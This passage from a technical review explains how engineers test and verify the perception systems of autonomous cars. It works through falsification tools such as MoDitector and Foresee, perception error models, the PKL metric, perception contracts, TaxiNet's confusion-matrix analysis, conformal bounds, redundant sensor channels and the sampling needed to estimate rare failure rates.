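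The researchers also linked images to scenarios by hand. For example, they decided that a distance setting of 0.2 in the picture represented 40 metres on the road. If a car drawn at that setting looked 60 metres away, the crash at 25 miles per hour would combine an image of a car at 60 metres with the physics of a car at 40. A simulator that renders each image from the car's current position avoids this problem. Dreossi and colleagues used one in a second experiment, where a small network had to detect cows on the road. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images they found led to a collision.

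AlexNet and Inception-v3 are about a decade old or more and label whole images instead of locating objects, so testers can learn little about current detectors from these networks' particular errors. Testers can still use the procedure with a newer network if they can replace that network with perfect and always-wrong versions. That is difficult for an end-to-end model with no separate classifier.

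### Searching for failures of one module: MoDitector

*MoDitector* extends the search from a single classifier to all the main modules of a driving system. It first examines the failures that two older search tools find when testing Pylot, an open-source modular driving system, in CARLA. BehAVExplor, which looks for varied driving behaviour, found 265 failures. In 190 of them, no single module could be held responsible, usually because several had made errors before the collision. Prediction caused 57 of the other 75, and perception caused only six. AVFuzzer, which looks for collisions, found 98 failures, 47 of which had no single responsible module.

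MoDitector therefore searches for what it calls a module-induced critical scenario. Such a scenario must meet three conditions:

- The system fails, which here means that the car collides with something.
- The chosen module makes an error.
- No other module makes an error.

In practice, the tool applies the second and third conditions only to the last half second before the collision. For each module, it needs an oracle, which is a rule for deciding whether the module's output was acceptable.

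| Module | How the tool measures its error | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1 minus the average overlap between detected and true boxes, with less weight for distant objects | 0.5 |
| Prediction | Largest distance between a forecast and the object's true later position, adjusted for perception's error and weighted by distance | 0.1 |
| Planning | Number of points where the planned path hits an object's forecast position | 0 |
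| Control | Difference between the planned and actual position, plus the difference in speed | 0.05 |

The adjustment keeps one module's mistakes from counting against the next. If perception places a car 1 metre too far left and prediction forecasts its movement correctly from there, the error counts only against perception. The planner is likewise judged against the objects and forecasts it received, even if they were wrong.

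The perception formula has two problems as printed. The weight of an object is (D − d)/D, where d is its distance and D is the range of perception. With a range of 50 metres, a car detected perfectly at 30 metres has a weight of 0.4, so the error is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, above the tolerance of 0.5. The formula also averages over detected objects, so missing a pedestrian completely may not count as an error. Unless the software handles these cases differently, the tool could count a correct detection as a perception error and miss the most dangerous kind of error.

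The search itself is evolutionary. Each scenario gets a feedback score:

score = (error of the chosen module − average error of the other modules, added up over the last half second) − smallest distance to another object

Suppose the part in brackets is 2.5 for one run, and the car came within 2 metres of another vehicle. Subtracting the distance gives a total of 0.5. In another run, the car came within 1 metre, but all the modules made equally large errors, so the part in brackets is 0 and the total is −1. A search based only on distance would continue from the second run, while MoDitector favours the first. MoDitector makes small changes to the weather and to other vehicles' speeds in high-scoring scenarios, and larger changes, including new routes, in low-scoring ones.

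The developers tested Pylot in four situations: joining a motorway, leaving one, and turning left and right at junctions without traffic lights. They repeated each three-hour search three times. The table gives the average number of single-module failures over the four situations.

| Module | Random sampling | Better of the two older tools | MoDitector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 7.7 | 18.3 | 55.3 |
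| Prediction | 23.3 | 25.3 | 75.3 |
| Planning | 34.0 | 34.3 | 71.7 |
| Control | 4.6 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

MoDitector found two to three times as many failures as the better older tool. Some advantage is unsurprising because the older tools were not designed to isolate modules, but the feedback score also contributed. Without the score's module-specific part, the search found 33 prediction failures instead of 75.3. Random sampling did about as well as the older tools for planning and nearly as well for prediction, similar to its earlier result against MORLOT, which it had matched.

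To check whether the chosen module had caused each failure, the developers reran the scenario with that module's output replaced by a correct one. This prevented about 89% of the perception and prediction failures and all of the planning and control failures. For planning and control, however, the "correct" output was to brake immediately, which can prevent many collisions regardless of their cause, so the 100% figures are weak evidence that the planner or controller was at fault.

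One run took about three minutes, so a three-hour search had time for roughly 61. In the motorway-joining situation, almost half of those runs ended in a failure attributed to prediction alone. Failures are much easier to find in a system that fails this often, so the tool might find far fewer in a mature commercial one.

### Why many module errors cause no failure

MoDitector's noise experiment, mentioned earlier, started with errors and counted the failures that followed. It disturbed one module's output at a time in 100 scenarios that Pylot had completed normally. For perception, it enlarged, shrank or moved the detected boxes by up to 10%, 20% or 50%. For prediction and planning, it moved points on the paths by up to the distances shown. The percentages shown are averages of three repeats.

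| Module | Small error | Failures | Medium error | Failures | Large error | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 10% | 3% | 20% | 4% | 50% | 19% |
| Prediction | 0.1 m | 1% | 0.5 m | 17% | 1 m | 45% |
| Planning | 0.1 m | 3% | 0.2 m | 15% | 0.5 m | 31% |

The paper reports that medium perception errors caused failures in 6% of scenarios, but its three repeats average 4%. Chance also visibly affected the results, as large perception errors caused failures in 29% of scenarios in one repeat and 9% in another.

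MoDitector's tolerance for prediction is 0.1, yet random errors of up to 0.1 metres caused a failure in only about 1% of scenarios. Some of the 190 unattributed failures may therefore have had one harmful error and one or more harmless ones that exceeded a tolerance. The developers suggest that correcting a single module could have prevented some of these failures.

The experiment does not show that Pylot tolerates perception errors in general. The noise changed the size and position of boxes but never removed one, so the experiment did not test the long run of missed detections that makes the braking car hit a pedestrian. A steady bias, such as placing every car half a metre too far away, would also probably do more harm than the random noise did.

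### Starting from near misses

Each run takes minutes, so recent work tries to learn more from finished runs. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, which starts with a run in which nothing went wrong. Foresee looks for moments when another road user came close to the car or crossed its path, and checks whether small changes in the car's speed or direction would have brought the two together. It then takes a short stretch of the run around each risky moment, changes the nearest road user's vehicle model or steering, and reruns only that stretch.

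In CARLA, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and was about 2.5 times as fast. Compared with SelfOracle, which predicts failures with a neural network, it exposed 38% more and was 1.4 times as fast. Running Foresee after DriveFuzz, an existing tool that alters whole scenarios, increased the number of failures exposed by up to 94%. Foresee looks for collisions and does not identify the module responsible, so a tester interested in a detector would still need to check the detector's output during the shortened run.

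This approach is limited to situations close to those in the original runs. If the detector misses pedestrians in grey coats but none appeared in those runs, changing another car's steering will not reveal the problem. MultiSim, described earlier, addresses a different limitation, which is that some failures occur in only one simulator.

### Implausible and unavoidable crashes

A common objection to falsification is that a program free to control everyone else on the road can always cause a crash, for example by making a pedestrian jump in front of the car or another driver swerve into its side. Engineers could then spend weeks on collisions that would never happen, or that no driver could have prevented.

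A tester can use simple physics to filter out some unavoidable crashes, such as the earlier case of a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead of the braking car. For less obvious cases, the tester can rerun the scenario with a perfect component and see whether the crash still happens.

Tuncali and colleagues answer the objection by searching for "glancing" cases, where the robustness value is close to zero. If a car hits something at very low speed, slightly earlier braking would probably have prevented the collision, so these cases are useful for finding the limits of a design. But the approach can miss the worst perception failures. If the detector never finds the pedestrian in the braking example, the car drives on at full speed and the robustness value after four seconds is about −29. A search for values near zero would rank a run with a value of −1 above this one, even though the failure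 at −29 is far more serious and a working detector would have prevented it.

A crash can be avoidable but still implausible. Adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely behaviour, so it works only as well as its model of what is likely. Corso and colleagues describe another method, used by Qin and colleagues in 2019, that penalises other road users for breaking traffic rules. This keeps the search from relying on reckless drivers, but too strong a penalty would also exclude people who cross on a red light, and an autonomous car has to cope with them. Giamattei and colleagues cite studies which found that other vehicles' manoeuvres caused more than 80% of accidents involving automated cars in California.

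To keep scenarios realistic, Foresee makes limited changes to ordinary runs and checks that a replacement vehicle fits into the available space. However, when it changes steering, it picks a random value from the full range the simulator accepts, so a car in the next lane could turn sharply into the tested car. This is physically possible, but it may be unlikely, and the tested car may be unable to avoid it.

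An implausible run can still lead to a realistic hazard. In the experiments by Giamattei and colleagues, TransFuser usually crashed after the car in front had stopped or hit an obstacle and was partly blocking the lane. The program often got the front car into that position by steering it into roadside objects, which few drivers would do. But broken-down and crashed cars do block lanes, and an autonomous car should be able to stop for one. The tester can check this by starting a new run with a stationary car in that position, far enough ahead for the tested car to stop.

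## Predicting the effect of a component's errors on the whole system

A search can show that a detector's error can cause a crash, but not how often the detector's everyday errors will. To predict that, a tester has to work out how the errors arise, how long they last, and how the rest of the car responds. The noise tests in *MoDitector* covered only the car's response, because they used chosen errors instead of errors measured from a real detector.

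### Simulating the errors instead of the sensors

A perception error model is a statistical stand-in for a car's sensors and perception software. The simulator passes it the true list of objects, and it returns a list that the car might have perceived, with some objects missing and others slightly out of place. The planner then drives using that second list. The errors come from real recordings, and each run takes little computing because the simulator doesn't have to render images.

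The idea appeared in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), whose models were made by hand. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted them to data in four steps:

1. Replay recorded sensor data through the perception software. They used the 1,000 recorded drives in nuScenes and the perception module of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.
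2. Match each perceived object to a labelled one at most 10 metres away. A labelled object with no match counts as a miss.
3. Sort the results by the object's direction (in 30-degree sectors), its distance (in 10-metre rings) and how much of it was visible (in four levels).
4. For each combination, estimate how likely the software is to lose an object it has just detected, and how likely it is to find one it has just missed. Then estimate the average size and spread of the errors in distance and direction.

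This gives seven numbers per combination. Where there are few examples, the fitting procedure pulls the numbers towards those of neighbouring zones.

The fourth step makes detection depend on the previous frame, which greatly affects safety. It uses a two-state Markov chain, in which an object is either detected or missed, and the chance of each state in the next frame depends only on the current one. The table compares four invented detectors, all with a recall of 90%. "Persistence" is the chance that a pedestrian missed in one frame is missed again in the next. The last column is the chance of missing the pedestrian in all nine frames available to the car in the earlier braking example, which equals 0.1 × persistence⁸.

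| Persistence | Chance of losing a detected pedestrian | Average length of a gap | Nine misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent misses) | 10% | 1.1 frames | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 50% | 5.6% | 2 frames | 1 in 2,560 |
| 70% | 3.3% | 3.3 frames | 1 in 173 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 10 frames | 1 in 23 |

A tester who matched only the 90% recall and simulated misses independently in each frame would use the first row for all four detectors. For a detector with 70% persistence, that would understate the risk by a factor of almost six million.

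Even the Markov chain can underestimate how often the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, because it gives every missed pedestrian the same chance of being found in the next frame. If one pedestrian in a thousand were also undetectable to the detector in the second row, it would miss the pedestrian in all nine frames about once in 720 approaches. A chain fitted to all the pedestrians together would have a persistence of 50.5% and would predict one such failure in about 2,300 approaches. To correct this, the tester would have to find out what the undetected people have in common and fit a separate chain for them.

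Piazzoni and colleagues fitted models for three sensor set-ups and ran Apollo with each 500 times in three simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian or the other vehicle, which they consider as serious as a collision.

| Scenario | Front camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
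| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the pedestrian scenario, all three set-ups detected the person about equally often, so recall alone would not have shown much difference between them. The camera set-up failed because it misjudged the person's position, and the planner therefore did not expect a collision. Adding a slow vehicle made the camera set-up safer because the car drove more slowly with two obstacles nearby.

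These figures do not show that cameras are unsafe in general, because the modelled car combined Apollo's software with the sensors of the nuScenes cars, and that mismatch may account for some of the position error. Zero failures in 500 runs also does not rule out a low failure rate. A set-up that failed in 0.5% of runs would have about an 8% chance of completing 500 without a failure. Innes and Ramamoorthy used error models with adaptive sampling to estimate rarer failures in emergency braking.

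The fitted models have other gaps. People labelled the nuScenes drives only twice a second, so a miss that begins and ends between two labels goes unrecorded. The models also leave out false detections, because they only add errors to objects that exist. A tester who wants to study ghost braking would have to add phantom objects, with a measured rate and duration for each zone. An error model is valid only if the car behaves with it as it would with its real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that checking this properly requires physical tests, and that comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier but weaker.

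*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) inserts chosen errors, including phantom objects, between perception and control, and compares the odds of a collision with and without them. Missed detections, blind regions, drifting angles, phantom objects and delays all raised the odds significantly. In the scenario tested, a steady drift in position brought the car closer to other objects but did not significantly increase collisions. Results like these can help an engineer decide which errors to measure and model most carefully.

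Engineers can also analyse an error model mathematically instead of sampling from it. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does so for random jumps, measurement noise and a bias that stays within a limit.

### Scoring an error by how much it changes the plan

Running a planner in simulation takes more effort than scoring a detector on recordings, so some researchers have tried to build the planner's response into the score. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car will drive, given a map and the objects around it. They run the network twice for each moment in a recording, first with the true objects and then with the detected ones. The score, called PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions over the next four seconds or so:

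PKL = Σ over future times of D(P ‖ Q), where D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the probability that the car will be in square x of a grid if the planner receives the true objects, and Q(x) is the same probability if it receives the detected ones. Each square is 30 by 30 centimetres. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

Suppose the car can reach only two squares, one by braking and one by carrying on. With a pedestrian ahead, the planner gives braking a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1, and the score is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind, the probability of braking might fall only to 0.88, for a score of about 0.002, although recall counts each of these errors equally, as one miss.

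Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the standard nuScenes detection score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and other properties. Both metrics got worse as the researchers added random errors to the true boxes. The researchers also deleted five vehicles from each scene and varied which five. The nuScenes score stayed about the same whichever vehicles were missing, but PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were close or moving fast.

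They then made pairs of flawed detections on which the two scores disagreed, and asked people recruited online which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, people agreed with PKL 79% of the time. Some comments suggested that not everyone understood the task. The study also measured which errors looked dangerous to people, and nobody checked which would have led to a crash.

The main objection to such metrics is that flaws in the planner distort the scores. The network that calculates PKL was trained to imitate recorded traffic, and the position it rated most likely was on average 1.27 metres from where the car really went. If the network responds too little to cyclists, a detector that misses them will still get a good score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which proposes another such metric, acknowledges that the scores depend on the planner and recommends testing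 the planner thoroughly beforehand and comparing only scores from the same planner. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that it is hard to make any metric fit every planner, because some planners cope well with false alarms and badly with wrong labels, while others do the opposite.

PKL also measures how much a plan changes, not how dangerous the change is. A false detection that makes the car slow down on an empty road could score as badly as a missed pedestrian. Like other open-loop scores, PKL leaves out errors that build up as the car drives.

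Several later metrics are meant to measure danger more directly. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates misses that could lead to a collision from those that could not, and uses the clearance the car needs instead of how well two boxes overlap. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision. Computing this score requires no planner, so it doesn't depend on any one planner's flaws, but it also can't show that a particular planner would fail to make that effort or would brake too late.

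*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tests how the planner responds to hypothetical objects and uses the results to guide perception. In a similar earlier test, Philion and colleagues placed a phantom object at each point of a grid and found that the most harmful positions were mostly on the car's likely path.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) scores prediction modules on both the accuracy and the variety of their forecasts, and weights the two according to how critical the situation is. If a cyclist might turn either way, forecasting both possibilities may help a planner more than a single forecast that is slightly more accurate on average. The combined score correlated more strongly with driving performance than the usual distance errors did.

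### Perception contracts

Sampled errors and planner-based scores give estimates. A perception contract supports a proof, though one that depends on an assumption about the detector. It specifies, for every true situation, which outputs perception may produce. Two things then have to hold:

- Conformance: the real perception system's output is always among the permitted ones.
- Correctness: whichever permitted output the controller receives, the car stays within a safe set of states.

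A simplified lane-keeping car shows how this works. The car is y metres from the centre of its lane, perception estimates the offset as z, and at each step the controller moves the car back by half the estimate, so its new offset is y − z/2. The car must stay within 1.2 metres of the centre. If it is 1.2 metres to the right and perception wrongly reports that it is in the middle, it stays where it is, which is still within the limit. Working through the other cases shows that a car that starts within the limit will stay there as long as the error is never more than 1.2 metres. The engineers can prove this without examining the neural network, but they still have to test whether the network's error ever exceeds 1.2 metres.

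In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) derive such limits, which they call abstractions. They divide the car's possible positions and headings into cells. In each cell, they fit a straight line relating the network's outputs to the true values, which accounts for any steady bias. An optimisation program then finds the smallest deviation from that line that could break the requirement, and they permit only outputs that deviate less. Finally, the program checker CBMC confirms that the controller's code meets the requirement for every permitted output.

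They applied this to a simulated electric car that used the lane-detection network LaneNet on straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, into 160 cells, the share of LaneNet's outputs within the permitted range varied from more than 90% in several cells to almost none in others.

Much of that shortfall came from the requirement rather than from LaneNet. The researchers required that the car's tracking error, which combines its offset and its heading, never grow from one step to the next. Under a similar rule, the simplified car could tolerate an error of 1 metre when it was 1 metre off centre, but only 10 centimetres when it was 10 centimetres off, and none in the middle of the lane, so the proof fails where the car is safest. A better requirement would allow small movements around the centre, as the 1.2-metre limit does.

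A figure of 90% does not mean a 90% chance of safe driving. Hsieh and colleagues sampled positions and conditions evenly, but real cars encounter some more often than others. An output outside the permitted range also does not necessarily cause a failure, because the worst case in each cell sets the range.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract in reverse while the car is driving. Their software works out which true situations could have produced the network's estimate, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. If a network tends to overestimate distances in fog, an estimate of 30 metres might mean a true distance anywhere from 20 to 32, and the car would brake as if the gap were 20. They tested this on 45 simulated runs in which a car following another had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept 33 of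 these runs safe, and in the runs it corrected, the car took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 to gaps in conformance, meaning that the range of possible situations, which they had learned from data, did not always include the true one.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure: TaxiNet

A contract treats all permitted errors alike, however often they occur. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, instead calculated the probability that a system will fail. They studied TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how many degrees its heading is off. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 metres from the line or its heading is off by more than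 35 degrees.

The researchers divided the distances into five categories and the headings into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. They recorded the results in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network put images from each true category into each predicted category. Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability.

| True heading | TaxiNet reports straight | TaxiNet reports left | TaxiNet reports right |
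|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

These probabilities replace the camera and the network. The controller is a short list of rules, such as "turn right if the aircraft is on the line and heading left", and a second list describes how each action moves the aircraft. The probabilities and the two lists together form a Markov chain for the whole system. PRISM, a program for analysing such chains, adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of states that end in a failure.

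The first two steering decisions can be worked out by hand from the published probabilities. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. TaxiNet often misclassifies this as heading left, and with a few rarer errors this gives a 26.6% chance that the controller turns the aircraft right. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and heading right. The chance of another right turn, which takes it past 35 degrees in the model, is 3.7%, so the chance of both turns is just under 1%. Two wrong turns to the left add almost nothing to this, because TaxiNet classifies left headings far more reliably than right ones. An engineer could conclude that more training images of right headings would help more than a general improvement in accuracy.

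PRISM needs less than a tenth of a second for a horizon of 30 steps, however large the neural network is. The answer depends on several assumptions, though:

- **Each image is a fresh draw.** The chain gives TaxiNet the same chance of an error whether or not it has just made one. Suppose that a shadow on the taxiway causes the first wrong report and raises the chance of another false "left" from 10.7% to 50%. The probability of failure within two decisions then rises from 1% to about 4.5%.
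- **The test images represent the conditions in use.** *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate matrices for bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the line and heading straight, TaxiNet was right on 964 bright images and reported one particular heading error on 44. In the dark it was right on 499 and reported that error on 621.
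- **The categories are fine enough.** The chain treats every position within a category alike, and it also treats errors in distance and heading as independent of each other.
- **The counts are accurate.** TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce no such mistakes about one time in eight.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure, to allow for errors in the counts. This calculation was much harder, and in two hours the program could not get beyond a horizon of four steps.

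They also added a check for patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany errors. It rejected 17.9% of the images, and TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 76% on the rest, up from 70% on all images. When the check rejects an image, the system takes another, stopping after ten rejections in a row. If rejections were independent, this would happen about once in 30 million attempts, but they may not be, since a dirty lens could spoil all ten images.

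*Scenario-based Compositional Verification* handles changing light by looking for an upper limit on the chance of failure per step that holds in every lighting condition and continues to hold after each step. If the limit were 0.1%, the chance of a failure within 100 steps would be at most about 9.5%, however the lighting changed. This result requires the list of lighting conditions to be complete.

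### Bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses measured errors to set a limit on the next one, without assuming that the errors follow any particular distribution. Suppose a tester records the largest perception error in each of 99 runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The largest error in a new run will be no greater than the 95th value with a probability of at least 95%. For N runs and an allowed failure probability of α, the limit is the value at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee requires only that the new run comes from the same process as the old ones, so that its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the order.

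Engineers can then use the limit in reachability analysis, which calculates every state the vehicle could reach at each step. If none of these states is unsafe, the vehicle is safe with at least the stated probability. A single limit for the whole run tends to be too cautious, because a detector that is poor in one corner is then assumed to be poor everywhere. Setting a separate limit at each step can be worse, because in a run of 90 steps each limit would be allowed a failure probability of only 0.05/90, and the tester would need at least 1,799 runs to calculate one.

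In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) divide the possible states into regions and calculate an error limit for each. They first tested this on Mountain Car, a toy problem in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The total size of the reachable sets was 21% smaller than with the best earlier method, which varies the limit over time. However, verification took 256 hours instead of 48, because the analysis had to follow a separate branch whenever the car might be in either of two regions. For a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar, the proven clearance from the walls rose only slightly, from 20.0 to 21.1 centimetres.

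A 95% guarantee allows one run in 20 to exceed the limit, which is much too weak for a car on a public road. By the same formula, a tester would need about a million runs to guarantee a failure probability of one in a million, and all of them would have to come from the conditions in which the car will drive.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address new conditions by building a chain like the one for TaxiNet but giving each probability as a range. They calculate the highest probability of failure within those ranges, then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that its true probabilities fall within the ranges. An engineer might then be 90% confident that at least 95% of runs will be safe. Wider ranges would raise the confidence but lower the minimum share of safe runs.

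### Two channels and the causes they share

If a developer cannot make one perception system reliable enough, they can add another. Suppose each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour, and the car is in danger only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures has a cause that disables both channels, such as spray from a lorry. If each channel fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is βp + ((1 − β)p)².

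| Shared fraction of failures | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 50 million hours |
| 0.1% | 9.1 million hours |
| 1% | 990,000 hours |
| 10% | 100,000 hours |

A shared fraction of 1% makes joint failures about 100 times as frequent. Almost all of them come from the shared causes, so reducing the channels' other errors would barely lower the joint failure rate. Adding a third channel would barely lower it either if the same spray blinded that channel too.

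Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built its approach around separate channels, one using only cameras and another only radar and lidar. Each is meant to perceive enough for the car to drive using that channel alone. Much of the appeal is that a single channel needs far less testing than the combined system would. Showing with 95% confidence that a channel fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure. Showing directly that a combined system fails less than once in 100 million hours would take about 300 million.

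Channels that use different sensors are likely to fail at different times, for physical reasons. Low sun, for example, can blind a camera but has no effect on radar. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) recommends different sensors and different software because two copies of one design tend to fail together. The channels also need separate hardware. In one of the designs in *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022), the camera, radar and lidar each have their own processor and power supply.

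The argument depends on independence, which the short test does not establish. With a shared fraction of 1%, the expected number of joint failures in 30,000 hours is 0.03. A tester would almost certainly see none, and would also see none if the channels were fully independent, even though the true joint failure rate would then be 100 times lower. Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. For example, a pedestrian behind a van is hidden from both the camera and the lidar. Two networks may also have learned from the same drives, labeled by the same people, and so both lack examples of someone in a wheelchair.

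The car also needs a rule for when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it gets the full protection against misses but brakes for both channels' false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes this drawback in a design that compares a main perception system with a different one used for safety. In that design, many harmless differences between the two systems can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. If the car brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but a miss by either channel is enough to cause a crash.

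Some designs include a channel with no learned components. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) combines the outputs of several AI perception models by voting, and keeps a separate channel of conventional software as a fallback. Voting helps when one model makes an unusual mistake, but it can't correct an error that most of the models share. The conventional channel is less likely to share an error that comes from training data, but it still can't detect an object hidden behind a van.

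Misses in single frames are far more common than joint failures on the road, so developers can look for shared causes without waiting for joint failures. If each channel misses 10% of pedestrians in recorded frames and their errors are independent, both should miss the same pedestrian in 1% of cases. If the recordings show 4%, the errors are not independent, and the tester can check whether hidden pedestrians, rain or something else explains the excess. An error model could then reproduce the measured overlap in simulation by sampling from four states (both channels detect the pedestrian, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does) rather than sampling each channel separately, which would lose the overlap.

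## Estimating how often the system fails

A regulator needs an estimated probability of failure to know how often to expect a crash, and a list of crashes found by a search program does not provide one. *MoDitector*, for example, chose runs that looked likely to fail, so its failure counts do not measure how often Pylot would fail in ordinary traffic. Corso and colleagues treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate tasks.

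To calculate a failure rate, the tester needs a distribution over scenarios, meaning how often each one occurs in the operating domain. Suppose the braking car hits one in 100 of the pedestrians it approaches in low sun and one in a million otherwise. If 1% of its approaches happen in low sun, it hits about 101 pedestrians per million overall. In a cloudier city, where only 0.1% of approaches happen in low sun, the same car hits about 11 per million.

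### Counting failures in ordinary traffic

The simplest method is plain sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling. The tester draws scenarios at random from the distribution, runs them all and counts the failures. If the failure probability is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Three million runs without a failure would give a bound of about one in a million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

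The same rule works for miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, estimates how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. It uses an American fatality rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. In the report's example, which Smith (2018) quotes in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a post to a system safety mailing list, 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would extend the test to about 435 million miles.

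Even then, the developer would have shown only that the cars' death rate is probably no higher than the limit. Measuring the rate with a relative standard error of 10% would require observing about 100 deaths, which would take 9.2 billion miles at the same rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, made a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had one crash involving death or serious injury per 134 million miles. A fleet replacing them would have to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. They call these test lengths optimistic because the formula assumes that the test miles are representative and that faults occur independently.

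Counting all crashes instead of only deaths makes the test much shorter. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, used RAND's graph to estimate that it would take about 1 million miles, a distance 100 cars could cover in a year. Bishop argued that seat belts and air bags will still keep most crashes in driverless cars from becoming fatal. This is reasonable for occupants, but seat belts and air bags don't protect pedestrians, and a car that has few minor crashes could still fail to brake for people at full speed. Waymo's fleet now drives enough miles for the company to publish crash rates with 95% confidence intervals, but a developer needs an estimate before release.

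Simulated runs put nobody in danger, but estimating how often a rare failure occurs still takes many of them. Plain sampling needs about 1/(pε²) runs to estimate a failure probability p with a relative standard error of ε. If p is one in a million and ε is 10%, that is 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail. *MoDitector* needed three minutes per run, and at that rate 1,000 simulators working in parallel would take about seven months.

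### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, then counting each one for less. The tester draws scenarios from an artificial distribution, here called the sampler, and gives every run a weight:

weight = probability of the scenario in real traffic / probability that the sampler produces it

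The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose the braking car fails only when a pedestrian in a grey coat steps out in low sun, which happens in one approach in a million. The sampler produces this situation in 10% of runs, so each failure has a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. In 900 runs, the tester expects 90 failures, and the estimate is 90 × 0.00001 / 900, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 900)), or 10%. Plain sampling would need about 110,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

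Real samplers do less well because their weights vary. If the sampler makes a choice at every time step, such as whether the detector misses the pedestrian, the run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 0.9 at each step gives a weight of about 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 gives about 14,000. A few runs with huge weights can then dominate the estimate.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

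Suppose the car also fails whenever someone is lying in the road, which happens in nine approaches in a million, so the true failure probability is ten in a million. If the sampler produces only upright pedestrians, the tester still gets an estimate of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10%. The 900 runs would give the same results for a car without the second weakness.

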